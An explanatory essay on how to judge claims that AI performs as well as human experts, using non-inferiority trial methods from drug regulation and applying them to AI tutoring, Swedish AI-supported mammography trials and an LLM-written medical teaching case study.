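# Rigorous standards for claims that AI matches human expert performance

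## What a claim of parity has to show

A parity claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs as well as human experts at some task. Developers, researchers or journalists might claim that pupils learn as much by practising with an AI tutor as with a human one, that a program finds tumours on scans as reliably as radiologists do, or that a language model identifies the risky clauses in a contract as well as an experienced lawyer. Similarly worded claims can rest on very different evidence, from forty cases in which the two scores happened to be close to thousands of cases collected by people who decided beforehand how large a shortfall would rule out parity.

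Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. A Tes news story, *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), describes how one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. A claim that AI is "less effective" needs the same scrutiny as a claim that it is "just as effective". For either claim, readers should want to know how big the difference is and how certain the estimate is, given the number of pupils.

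Medicine has an established way of testing a claim that one treatment is "no worse than" another, which grew out of an ethical difficulty. The clearest way to show that a new drug works is to compare patients who receive it with patients who receive a placebo (a dummy treatment). But when a dangerous illness already has an effective treatment, doctors cannot withhold it from half the patients, so the company tests its new drug against the old one. The company often does not expect the new drug to be more effective. The drug may have fewer side effects or a simpler dosing schedule, and these benefits may justify a small loss of effect. The company has to show that any such loss is small.

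A study designed to show that a new option is no worse than an existing one is called a non-inferiority trial. The comparator might be the old drug in medicine, or a defined group of human experts in a study of AI. The trial succeeds when the data rule out that the new option is worse than the comparator by more than a margin set in advance, which is the largest shortfall that would still count as "no worse". An AI tutor that costs little and is available at midnight can be worth using without outperforming human tutors, just as a drug with a simpler dosing schedule can be worth using without outperforming the old drug. Its supporters need the same kind of evidence that it is no worse.

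### Where the rules come from

Four texts and a checklist contain most of the rules. The oldest are two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common standards. E9 sets out statistical principles for clinical trials. E10 covers how to choose a control group, including when comparing a new treatment with an existing one can count as evidence that the new one works.

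The main American text is the Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which gives companies non-binding advice on designing and analysing these trials. Its European counterpart is the European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which is to replace two older papers, one on choosing margins and one on switching between objectives. The agency took comments from November 2025 to 31 May 2026 and still lists the text as a draft on its website, so the wording may change.

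The checklist comes from CONSORT, a group that sets standards for reporting randomised trials. CONSORT has an extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials, and EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) announced the current version, which is aligned with the 2010 edition of the main checklist. The regulators' texts concern drugs, but their statistical methods apply to any comparison of two success rates.

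### Four statements that sound alike

On a task with a clear right answer, let *E* be the experts' true success rate and *A* the AI's. Researchers can't observe either rate directly, so they estimate *A* − *E* from a sample of cases and compute a 95% confidence interval around the estimate. If they repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. The four statements that people confuse are all about where this interval lies. Δ (delta) is the margin.

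"No significant difference" means that the interval includes zero. The researchers tested the hypothesis that *A* and *E* are equal and failed to reject it. A tiny study will usually produce this result whether or not they are equal. Suppose experts get 90% of cases right and the AI gets 80%, so the AI makes twice as many mistakes. With 100 cases for the AI and another 100 for the experts, about half of all such studies would find no significant difference. The result is therefore not evidence of parity on its own, because it may only reflect too little data.

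Superiority means that the whole interval lies above zero. The AI is better than the experts, but the difference may be trivial.

Non-inferiority requires only that the lower end of the interval be above −Δ. The interval may extend below zero, so the AI may be somewhat worse, but the data exclude a shortfall as large as the margin.

Equivalence means that the whole confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ, which rules out a large difference in either direction. Manufacturers need this to show that a generic drug acts like the original. A drug that is far better than its comparator is non-inferior but not equivalent, which is why the FDA dropped the name "clinical equivalence trials" for studies that test in only one direction.

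For most claims about tutoring, diagnosis and law, a meaningful parity claim is a claim of non-inferiority at a stated margin, even though "matches" sounds like equivalence in ordinary speech. Most people who would use an AI diagnostician do not object to one that beats the doctors, but they need to know that it is not worse. Equivalence is the right standard for some tasks, such as marking exam essays, where an AI is wrong if it marks either higher or lower than the examiners.

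### The hypotheses and the interval rule

An ordinary significance test starts from the presumption that the two options are equal and asks whether the data are strong enough to overturn it. A non-inferiority test starts from the presumption that the new option is unacceptably worse:

- Null hypothesis: *E* − *A* ≥ Δ. The AI falls short of the experts by the margin or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: *E* − *A* < Δ. The AI falls short by less than the margin, or does not fall short at all.

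The researchers have to reject the null hypothesis to claim non-inferiority. To do so they take the observed difference *d* (AI minus experts) and its standard error *SE*, and ask how far *d* lies above −Δ:

$$z = \frac{d + \Delta}{SE}$$

Analysts reject the null hypothesis when *z* exceeds 1.96, which keeps the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority at 2.5% or less. This condition is equivalent to *d* − 1.96 × *SE* > −Δ, where the left-hand side is the lower limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference. Regulators' rule is therefore to compute this interval and declare non-inferiority if all of it lies above −Δ. EMA states the rule in this form. FDA subtracts the test drug's result from the control's, so its equivalent rule requires the upper limit of the interval to lie below Δ.

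If we presume that the AI and the experts perform equally, a study with too few cases leaves that presumption standing, and careless readers take this as support for parity. If we instead presume that the AI is inferior, such a study can't support a claim of parity, so a team that wants to make that claim has a reason to collect more cases.

Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass* that the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior", and that a new treatment can be inferior and non-inferior at once. In their example, the margin is 3 and the interval runs from −2.7 to −1.5. (The upper limit is printed without its minus sign, but their reasoning uses −1.5.) The interval lies above −3, so the new drug is non-inferior, and below zero, so it is also worse. The findings don't conflict because the drug is worse by an amount that somebody judged tolerable beforehand.

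Schumi and Wittes sort the possible results of a non-inferiority trial into five patterns. With a margin of five percentage points, and with a column for equivalence, they look like this:

| 95% interval, AI minus experts (points) | Against zero | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 to +8 | AI better | Yes | Not shown |
| −3 to +3 | No significant difference | Yes | Yes |
| −9 to +4 | No significant difference | Not shown | Not shown |
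| −4 to −1 | AI worse | Yes | Yes |
| −9 to −2 | AI worse | Not shown | Not shown |

"No significant difference" appears beside both a successful parity claim and a failed one, so the phrase alone doesn't distinguish them. In the last row, the interval from −9 to −2 shows that the AI is worse than the experts, but not that it is worse by more than the margin, because a true shortfall of three points would fit the data. To show an unacceptable shortfall, researchers would need an interval entirely below −5.

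### One two-point gap, two studies

Suppose that researchers give 100 cases to an AI and another 100 to a panel of experts. The AI gets 88 right and the experts get 90. The standard error of the difference between two independent proportions is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{100} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100}} \approx 0.044$$

or about 4.4 percentage points. The difference is −2 points and the 95% interval runs from about −10.7 to +6.7. It includes zero, so there is no significant difference, and a press release could truthfully report as much. The same interval includes a shortfall of ten points, which would mean an AI that makes about twice as many mistakes as the experts. At a margin of five points the study does not show non-inferiority, and it does not do so at a margin of ten either.

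Now suppose the percentages stay the same but each side has 2,000 cases. The standard error falls to about one point, and the interval runs from about −3.9 to −0.1. The whole interval is below zero, so the AI is significantly worse than the experts, but it is also above −5, so the AI is non-inferior at a five-point margin. Only the large study gives grounds to rely on the AI, even though its result looks worse for the AI than the small study's when judged by significance alone.

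The large study would fail at a three-point margin, because its interval reaches below −3. It therefore matters who chose five points, when and why. Regulators base the margin on earlier trials of the comparator and on clinical judgement, and they require it in writing before anyone sees the data. A team that saw the interval first could always choose a margin wide enough to pass.

The arithmetic above assumes that the AI and the experts get separate sets of cases. In diagnosis and law it is often easy to give both the same cases, and the precision then depends on how often one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose the scores on 100 shared cases are again 90 for the experts and 88 for the AI, with only the experts right on six cases and only the AI right on four. The interval narrows to about −8.2 to +4.2. This is a better design for the same number of cases, but the result is still far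 from showing non-inferiority at five points.

### How many cases a parity claim needs

The number of cases required on each side follows from the same quantities:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [A(1-A) + E(1-E)]}{(\Delta - (E - A))^2}$$

The term *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.96 for a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, which is the risk of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin. The term *z*<sub>β</sub> is 1.28 for 90% power, which is the chance of passing an AI that has the assumed success rate. The expression in square brackets is the variability of a right-or-wrong score. The denominator is the square of the distance between the true shortfall and the margin.

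If the AI and the experts both succeed 90% of the time, the distance in the formula is the whole margin. The formula then gives about 757 cases on each side for a five-point margin and 190 for a ten-point margin. Because the distance is squared, halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed, and a two-point margin would take more than 4,700 on each side. By the same formula, with 100 cases on each side and a five-point margin, an AI exactly as good as the experts would pass only about one time in five.

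These figures assume that the AI is as good as the experts. FDA notes that a slightly less effective drug needs a larger trial and a slightly more effective one a smaller trial, and the same applies to AI. If the AI's true rate is 88% against the experts' 90%, the five-point margin leaves three points of room, and the study needs about 2,280 cases in each group instead of 757. If the AI's true rate is 92%, about 350 are enough. A developer who suspects that the AI is slightly worse than the experts therefore needs a study about six times as large as a developer who suspects that it is slightly better.

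Because this kind of study is so expensive, researchers may be tempted to run a modest study that aims to show the AI is better, then claim a match if the difference is not significant. Drug companies have faced the same temptation, and regulators have mostly ruled this out. According to EMA, changing a trial's objective from superiority to non-inferiority after it has started is rarely acceptable, because the sponsors may be trying to rescue a failed trial, will probably not have fixed a suitable margin in advance, and may have the wrong comparator for the new purpose. FDA likewise does not accept a non-inferiority claim if the margin was set after the results were known.

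Testing non-inferiority first and superiority second causes little trouble. If the interval from a planned non-inferiority trial lies above zero as well as above −Δ, researchers can claim superiority too. With a single main outcome and a single dose, FDA sees no added risk of a false positive in this sequence, though EMA wants even this step in the plan from the start. Schumi and Wittes are a little more relaxed about starting with superiority and falling back on non-inferiority, and would allow it if the researchers had fixed the margin beforehand. In practice, when this fallback is ruled out, it is usually because they had not. Researchers who set out to show that an AI beats radiologists, with no margin in the protocol, cannot claim parity from a null result afterwards.

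### Why carelessness can help

Most errors in running a comparison make the two sides look more alike than they are. In a superiority trial, this makes the researchers' claim harder to prove. If patients forget their pills or assessors record outcomes badly, a real advantage looks smaller and the trial can fail to detect it. Researchers who want a positive result therefore have a strong incentive to be careful.

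In a non-inferiority trial, the same shift towards zero moves the result away from −Δ and so towards success. Schumi and Wittes write that such trials "tend to reward the careless". FDA lists faults such as vague entry criteria, patients who do not keep to their treatment, other medicines with overlapping effects, poor measurement and heavy dropout. Each can shrink the observed gap and produce a false finding of non-inferiority, and statisticians can usually do little to correct for these faults once the trial is over.

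Schumi and Wittes describe an extreme case in which a randomisation fault makes each of the two groups a half-and-half mix of patients on the new drug and patients on the old. A superiority test would correctly find no advantage for the new drug, but a non-inferiority test would very probably pass it, however bad it was. A similar fault could reverse the result of an AI study. Suppose the experts are right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, with 2,000 cases on each side and a five-point margin. Properly run, the study would give a confidence interval of roughly −12 to −8 points for the AI's accuracy minus the experts', and the AI would clearly fail. If a labelling fault scrambles the records so that half of the answers on each side belong to the other, both sides score about 85%, the interval runs from about −2 to +2, and the AI passes.

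Milder faults also shrink the measured difference. If graders rush and mark half of the answers more or less at random, a true ten-point shortfall looks like five. If some of the experts secretly consult the same AI, their scores move towards the AI's. Both faults reduce the study's ability to detect a real difference, which regulators call assay sensitivity. Low assay sensitivity makes a claim of superiority harder to establish and a claim of non-inferiority easier.

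Not every flaw in a study makes parity easier to show. Errors that add scatter without changing the average gap widen the interval and make non-inferiority harder to show, as does a small sample. A bias towards similarity favours the AI only if the AI is actually worse than the experts. If the AI is better, the bias hides its advantage and makes the test stricter than necessary. Nobody knows in advance which is true, so EMA expects sponsors to choose their statistical methods as if the new treatment were worse, because that is when a false claim is most likely.

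### Better than nothing, or no worse than the expert

A successful non-inferiority trial can establish either of two different claims, which EMA calls absolute and relative efficacy. Absolute efficacy is the weaker claim, and drug regulators have usually been more interested in it. It means that the new treatment beats placebo or no treatment. Where a placebo group would be unethical, the company infers this indirectly. Earlier trials showed that the old drug beats placebo by a certain amount, and the new trial shows that the new drug is worse than the old one by less than that amount, so the new drug must have some effect. Relative efficacy means that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a clinically acceptable amount.

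The FDA's methods aim to show that a new drug is effective, and a drug can meet that standard without being "as effective or even nearly as effective" as its comparator. A successful trial only rarely justifies calling the two drugs similar.

Suppose that, over a term, pupils with a human tutor gain ten marks more than pupils with no tutor, and pupils with an AI tutor gain four marks more. If researchers set their margin at the full ten marks, a large enough trial will rule out a loss of that size, and they can declare the AI tutor non-inferior to human tutors. This meets the standard for absolute efficacy, because it shows that the AI tutor does some good. But a head teacher who reads "non-inferior to human tutors" and lets the tutors go would lose six of the ten marks that human tutoring adds. Readers need to know the size of the margin and the reasoning behind it to tell whether "non-inferior"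 means that the AI does some good or that it performs about as well as humans.

A parity claim about AI is a claim of relative efficacy, so it needs the stricter margin. Regulators do not always require this of drugs. EMA commonly expects it where losing part of the old drug's effect could lead to serious, long-term or irreversible harm. FDA has had to defend its stricter margin against the complaint that the law requires a drug to work, but not to work as well as its rivals. It cites a 1995 Clinton administration policy statement that a new therapy must be as effective as approved alternatives when the disease is life-threatening, may cause irreversible damage or is dangerously contagious. For milder conditions, a weaker drug can still be useful, provided that nobody markets it as equal to the stronger one. An AI tutor that is better than no tutor may likewise be useful to a school that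 cannot afford human tutors, provided that nobody claims it is equal to them.

The stricter test requires a larger study, but it has one advantage. EMA observes that a margin narrow enough to exclude an unacceptable loss should also be narrow enough to show that the new treatment beats placebo. The reverse does not hold, so a team that has shown only that its AI is better than nothing would need a second, larger study before it could claim to match the experts.

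## The margin: how much worse still counts as matching

The same data can pass at one margin and fail at another, so regulators have written at length about how to set the margin. FDA defines M1 as the full effect over placebo that researchers can rely on the existing drug to have, and M2 as the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. A new drug that loses less than M1 still does some good, but it must lose less than M2 to be an acceptable substitute for the existing drug.

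FDA's example is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, which researchers compared with an older one, streptokinase. Pooled placebo-controlled trials suggested that streptokinase cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval reaching down to 2.1. M1 was therefore 2.1 points, the cautious end of the interval. M2 was 1.05 points, based on the clinical judgement that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and FDA approved the drug.

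M2 can never be larger than M1. If the old drug has only a small effect, a doctor might reasonably think that a loss somewhat larger than that effect is unimportant, but a trial that ruled out only the larger loss would leave open the possibility that the new drug does nothing. FDA would rarely accept a result whose interval reaches past M1, but it may forgive a narrow miss on M2, such as ruling out a 52% loss where the plan called for 50%, because M2 is a matter of judgement. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that one of drug companies' main complaints about the 2010 draft was a "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined M2, and that FDA offered no new definition in the final version.

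### The fixed-margin method, step by step

The usual way to get from old trials to a margin is the fixed-margin method. EMA works through an example on an unnamed scale where higher scores are better:

1. Pool the earlier trials of the comparator against placebo. Here the comparator beats placebo by 13 points, with a standard error of 1.53 and a 95% interval from 10 to 16.
2. Take the lower end of that interval, 10, as M1. The true effect is probably larger, but a larger M1 would risk passing a drug that does nothing.
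3. Decide what fraction *q* of the effect the new drug must keep. If *q* is 60%, the drug may lose 40% of 10, so the margin is 4.
4. Run the new trial, compute the 95% interval for the new drug minus the comparator, and check that all of it lies above −4.

In symbols, with *C* − *P* for the comparator's estimated effect over placebo and *SE*<sub>H</sub> for the standard error from the historical trials:

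$$M_1 = (C - P) - 1.96 \, SE_H \qquad M_2 = (1 - q) \, M_1$$

The method is also called 95%-95%, after its two intervals, one from the old trials and one from the new. In EMA's example the new drug comes out 5 points better than the comparator, with an interval from −1 to 11. The trial succeeds because −1 is above −4. In the worst case, the drug keeps (10 − 4)/10 = 60% of the comparator's effect. A loss of 4 would leave 69% if the comparator's true effect is 13, and 75% if it is 16.

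### The synthesis method

Statisticians can also combine the old and new trials in one calculation, called the synthesis method. They choose what fraction of the comparator's effect the new drug must keep, without setting a margin in points. To test whether a drug keeps 60% of the comparator's effect, they add 40% of that effect to the difference between the new drug and the comparator, and check that the interval for the sum lies above zero. With EMA's numbers, the sum is 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2 and the interval runs from 4.1 to 16.3, so the drug passes again.

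The two methods differ in how they add up uncertainty. For the comparison of the new drug with an imagined placebo, the fixed-margin method in effect adds the two standard errors, and the synthesis method adds their squares and takes the root:

$$SE_{fixed} = SE_H + SE_N \qquad SE_{synthesis} = \sqrt{SE_H^2 + SE_N^2}$$

where *SE*<sub>N</sub> belongs to the new trial. In the example that gives 4.59 against 3.42. The fixed-margin method is always the stricter of the two, and sometimes this changes the verdict. Suppose that the new drug had come out half a point worse than the comparator, with a standard error of 2. Its interval would run from −4.4 to +3.4 and it would fail at a margin of 4. Under the synthesis method the sum would be 4.7, with a lower limit of 0.6, and the same drug would pass.

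FDA generally recommends the fixed-margin method but will consider the synthesis method for M2. EMA might accept the synthesis method to show that a drug beats placebo, but not to show that it comes close enough to its comparator, because doctors can't judge whether a loss is tolerable unless it is stated on the scale of the outcome. Claims that AI matches experts are also about closeness, so they need a stated number too.

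### The constancy assumption

Both methods assume that the comparator works as well now as it did in the old trials, and the new trial can't check this without a placebo group. Regulators call this the constancy assumption. If the comparator in EMA's example now beats placebo by only 3 points, a drug that is 3.5 points worse than the comparator is worse than placebo, but it would still pass a large enough trial with a margin of 4.

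The comparator's effect can shrink because other care improves, because researchers enrol different patients, or because they measure the outcome differently. FDA's example is ACE inhibitors for heart failure, which reduced deaths in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Beta blockers and spironolactone have since become standard, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors add as much on top of them. Requiring a new treatment to preserve a substantial fraction of the comparator's effect gives some protection against this. FDA nonetheless discourages automatically halving M1 to be safe, and asks sponsors to give the specific reason the effect might have changed and to use data to decide how much to discount it.

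A treatment's effect can be more stable across settings when it is expressed as a ratio than as a difference in percentage points. Death rates among untreated heart-attack patients were falling, so the same proportional benefit from streptokinase amounted to fewer points each year, and the margin for later clot-dissolving drugs was set as a ratio of death rates. FDA gives the example of a drug that always cuts failures by a quarter. Its effect is 20 points where 80% of patients on placebo fail, but only 5 points where 20% fail. A 20-point margin taken from the first setting would be meaningless in the second, where it is four times the drug's whole effect.

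An AI tutor raises the same difficulty. In trials that compared human tutoring with no tutoring ten years ago, the untutored pupils had a textbook and perhaps a parent to help them. Today some untutored pupils would also ask a chatbot for help with their homework. If that has narrowed the gap between tutored and untutored pupils, a margin derived from the older trials is too wide.

### EMA's rules, and where FDA is looser

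EMA's draft has the fullest set of rules for claiming that a treatment is close to its comparator. Sponsors must fix the margin in advance and justify it clinically, and setting it as a fraction of the comparator's effect does not count as a clinical justification. Schumi and Wittes illustrate why with a childhood vaccine that prevents 96% of cases. A new oral vaccine that prevented 48% would keep half of that effect and spare the child an injection, but hardly any parent would want it.

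The margin should also be smaller than the minimal clinically important difference, which is the smallest change in an outcome that matters to patients. Researchers who know this figure are often tempted to use it as the margin, but the EMA points out that an acceptable difference has to be smaller than one that matters to patients. The margin should be considerably smaller, too, than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still regard as effective.

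EMA also bars sponsors from widening the margin at the planning stage because they expect the new treatment to be safer, cheaper or more convenient. If a drug has such an advantage, sponsors should show it as a separate result and let regulators weigh it against any loss of effect. FDA, however, lets sponsors choose a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects or some other advantage over existing treatments. Low cost and constant availability are the main attraction of most AI services, so a developer who followed FDA could argue for a generous margin almost every time. EMA's rule is better for parity claims, because a low price doesn't make an AI tutor as good as a human one.

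Finally, sponsors may not choose a margin just because they can afford to test it. If no feasible trial could rule out a meaningful loss, EMA wants them to say that they can't show non-inferiority to the expected standard. Schumi and Wittes say it is "not exactly a secret" that investigators usually work out how much money they have, then how large a trial it will buy, and then how to justify a margin that such a trial can meet. An underfunded team mostly hurts its own chances in a superiority trial, but in a non-inferiority trial it can make up for a small sample by choosing a wide margin. FDA still makes some allowance for cost. It accepts that large heart-disease trials will rarely require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's effect, because the trials would become too big to run.

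### What "placebo" means for an AI claim

M1 is the comparator's effect over placebo, but there is no placebo for a tutorial or a legal opinion. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, discusses the same problem in psychotherapy, surgery and acupuncture, where it is often unclear which part of the treatment is the active ingredient and hard to build a convincing placebo. Where there is no good placebo, Axelsson suggests measuring the comparator against something very basic, such as a waiting list or a minimal intervention.

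For an AI claim, the baseline could be no service at all, a novice, or a static aid such as a hint sheet or checklist. The choice changes M1 a good deal. Suppose that pupils average 60 marks with no help, 63 with written hints, 66 with a novice tutor and 70 with an expert tutor. Leaving statistical uncertainty aside, M1 is 10 marks against no help, 7 against the hints and 4 against the novice. If researchers set the margin at half of M1, it comes to 5, 3.5 or 2 marks. At a margin of 5, a large trial would find an AI tutor exactly as good as the novice to be non-inferior to the expert. Any margin for a claim to match experts therefore has to be smaller than the gap between experts and novices, or the claim is not evidence of expertise.

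The choice of measure matters as much as the baseline. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that when two Swedish radiologists read each mammogram in the ordinary way, they found about 5 cancers and raised about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women. A program that declared every woman healthy would miss all of the cancers but raise no false alarms, so it would make fewer mistakes than the radiologists. The screening trials count cancers because experts score worse than this useless program on overall accuracy, and no margin could justify a parity claim on that measure.

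Breast screening also has a real baseline for one kind of AI claim. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, and developers propose that AI take over some or all of the second reader's work. The "placebo" is then a single radiologist. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the second reader added 0.44 detected cancers per 1,000 women screened. That figure is a natural M1, although strictly M1 should be the lower end of the confidence interval around it.

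### Three places to find a margin

A margin can be based on how a shortfall would affect the person served, how much the expert improves on a baseline, or how much experts differ in performance.

The best basis for the margin is the consequences of worse performance, because the margin sets how much loss is acceptable and the patient, pupil or client bears that loss. EMA insists on this kind of justification for claims of closeness, and advises sponsors to consult experts or patient representatives where there is little clinical evidence. Schumi and Wittes suggest asking a panel of clinicians to imagine 100 patients and say how many worse outcomes they could accept. In many fields, however, nobody has worked out the figure. Axelsson cites a 2008 review in which the smallest difference that mattered on patient questionnaires was typically a quarter to a half of a standard deviation. But such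 figures often describe one person's change, and a change too small for one pupil to notice can matter when it is the average for a whole country's pupils. Setting a margin is harder still in law, where a five-point margin on "risky clauses found" treats a missed notice period and a missed unlimited liability clause as the same loss.

Axelsson offers a consistency check for choosing the margin. If researchers in a field treat an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations as worth reporting when a new method wins, they can't call a shortfall of the same size unimportant when it loses. Likewise, AI developers who advertise a two-point gain over a rival's model are inconsistent if they later describe a five-point shortfall against doctors as a match.

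A margin based on the expert's effect over a baseline comes from data and guards against the serious mistake of calling something non-inferior when it is worthless. Axelsson describes a widespread rule of thumb for trials that the margin should be no more than half of the lower end of the interval for the comparator's effect over a minimal control. If that lower end is 5, the margin can be at most 2.5. However, few AI studies have such data, the answer depends on the baseline, and half of a very large effect is still a very large loss, as with the vaccine. The expert's effect therefore gives a ceiling for the margin, and somebody still has to choose a number below it.

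The spread among experts is the easiest basis for a margin to measure, and there is a decent argument for using it. Patients get whichever radiologist is on duty. If the health service accepts that some radiologists find noticeably more cancers than others, an AI inside that range exposes patients to no risk that the service doesn't already accept. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) set their margin this way in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Earlier research had found that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter, and a meeting of radiologists and statisticians, including three of the authors, agreed on a 15% margin.

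But the health service's tolerance of a spread among radiologists doesn't mean it would choose a loss of the same size. The test also gets easier as the profession gets less consistent, a weakness shared by tests built on agreement among experts. Subtracting the 15% gap between the top and bottom quarters from the average also sets the bar well below the bottom quarter. If the top quarter of radiologists score 100 and the bottom quarter 85, an average radiologist scores about 92.5, and an AI that is 15% worse than average scores under 79.

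The margin should be based on the consequences of worse performance and should be no larger than the expert's effect. The spread among experts is at most a check on whether the margin is realistic.

### Two Swedish breast-screening trials

MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, two read those with a score of 10, and the program marked suspicious areas on the images with the highest scores. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

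The margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. Lång and colleagues say they chose it by considering the interplay between the radiologists' workload and the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit had to be below 1.20, so the result met the margin.

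In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial by Dembrower and colleagues, two radiologists and an AI program independently assessed mammograms from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case, using the AI's findings, and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of first readers would have found.

| Compared with two radiologists | Outcome | Limit set by the margin | Ratio (95% interval) | Room left |
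|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI: AI sorts mammograms and marks suspicious areas | Interval cancers | Below 1.20 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | 0.02 |
| ScreenTrustCAD: one radiologist plus AI | Cancers found | Above 0.85 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | 0.15 |
| ScreenTrustCAD: AI as the only first reader | Cancers found | Above 0.85 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | 0.08 |

ScreenTrustCAD's margin is much wider than MASAI's, though the two look similar. In MASAI's control group, screening caught 73.8% of the cancers and missed 26.2%. MASAI's margin would let the missed share rise by a fifth, to 31.4%. ScreenTrustCAD's margin, a 15% drop in cancers found, would lower the share caught in the same group to 62.7% and raise the missed share to 37.3%, an increase of more than two-fifths. A margin that looks modest when measured on cancers found can be large when converted to cancers missed, so readers should convert it before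 deciding whether to accept it.

Comparing the two margins with the second reader's contribution is another way to judge them, though a rough one, because the figure of 0.44 per 1,000 is an average from other screening programmes. In ScreenTrustCAD two radiologists found 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin would tolerate a loss of about 0.67 per 1,000, which is more than the second reader adds. If the researchers had dropped the second radiologist without a replacement, the expected ratio would have been about 0.90. Their method for calculating intervals would have put the lower limit near 0.87, and a single unaided radiologist would have passed as non-inferior to two. By this estimate, the margin broke FDA's rule that M2 must not exceed M1.

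In this case it did little harm, because one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The lower limit was just above 1, so this combination would have passed at any margin and could be called superior. The margin matters more for AI as the only first reader. Its lower limit of 0.93 would pass at a 10% margin and fail at 5%, so a health service that wanted to remove both first readers would need to decide which margin to accept.

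MASAI's result depends more on its margin. That margin, a 20% increase on 1.76, allows about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. Removing the second reader would add 0.44 if every cancer missed as a result became an interval cancer. Some would instead be found at the next screening round, so the true figure is lower, possibly lower than the margin. The trial ruled out an increase of more than about 0.32 per 1,000, which does not comfortably exclude the loss from single reading without AI. A margin designed to keep half of the second reader's benefit would have been at most 12.5%, and the upper limit of 1.18, an 18% increase, exceeds that.

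The other evidence from MASAI favours AI. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The interim analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The point estimate for interval cancers was also better with AI. A health service has good reason to think that the AI-supported arrangement is at least as good as two radiologists, but much of that confidence comes from the direction of these results, and meeting the margin alone would be weaker evidence.

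The upper limit came close to 1.20 because interval cancers are rare. The rates imply only about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If both groups had had about 88 each, the upper limit would have been near 1.34 and the trial would have failed, so it succeeded only because the AI group had fewer interval cancers. If the two ways of reading were equally good, a trial with a 10% margin would need roughly two million women for an 80% chance of success. In this situation EMA wants sponsors to admit that they can't meet the standard, but it is hard to blame screening researchers for preferring a trial of 100,000 women to none.

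The MASAI researchers also built an expected saving in radiologists' time into the margin. EMA advises drug sponsors against this in a draft that appeared after the trial had finished enrolling. The saving was real, with 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group, and FDA's approach would allow it to count. It would still have been clearer to base the margin on the harm to women and report the saved time separately.

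Reports of the trial also described a "no worse" result as "better". ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI cuts the rate of breast cancer diagnosis in the following years by 12%. That is the best estimate, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and the trial did not show superiority on this outcome.

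### Half a mark out of ten

Education has no equivalent of the meta-analysis on second readers, and a trial from China shows how a margin is set in that field. In *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, Zuo, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 403 medical students and junior doctors to study either surgical cases that clinicians had compiled from real patients or versions of the same cases written by Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Senior surgeons reviewed both sets, and all participants then took the same ten-question test.

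The margin was half a mark out of ten. The trial report describes it as exploratory and "not a validated minimal educationally important difference". It justifies the margin on the grounds that half a mark was 5% of the total score and less than one question, and that AI-written cases might have advantages such as easier updating and less exposure of patients' records. The last reason again uses an expected benefit to help set a margin. Nobody could calculate M1, because the trial had no group without cases and no test beforehand. If studying the cases raises scores by less than half a mark, AI cases that teach nothing could have met this margin.

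The trial did not meet its margin of 0.5 marks. The group with real cases averaged 4.95 and the AI group 4.61, a difference of −0.335 with an interval from −1.006 to +0.337, so the lower limit was about twice as far from zero as the margin. The study was also far too small. The authors had planned for a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, which required 142 people in each group, but the actual figure was 3.35, which by the same formula requires about 700. With about 190 people in each group, the interval extended 0.67 marks either side of the estimate, so the trial would have failed even if both groups had the same average score.

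The larger spread also made the margin much stricter than the authors intended. Half a mark was a third of the expected standard deviation but only 0.15 of the actual one. They rightly reported the comparison as unresolved. They did not claim that the two sets of cases were interchangeable or that the AI's were worse, and they recommended AI cases only as a supplement under a teacher's supervision.

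### Drift through successive comparisons

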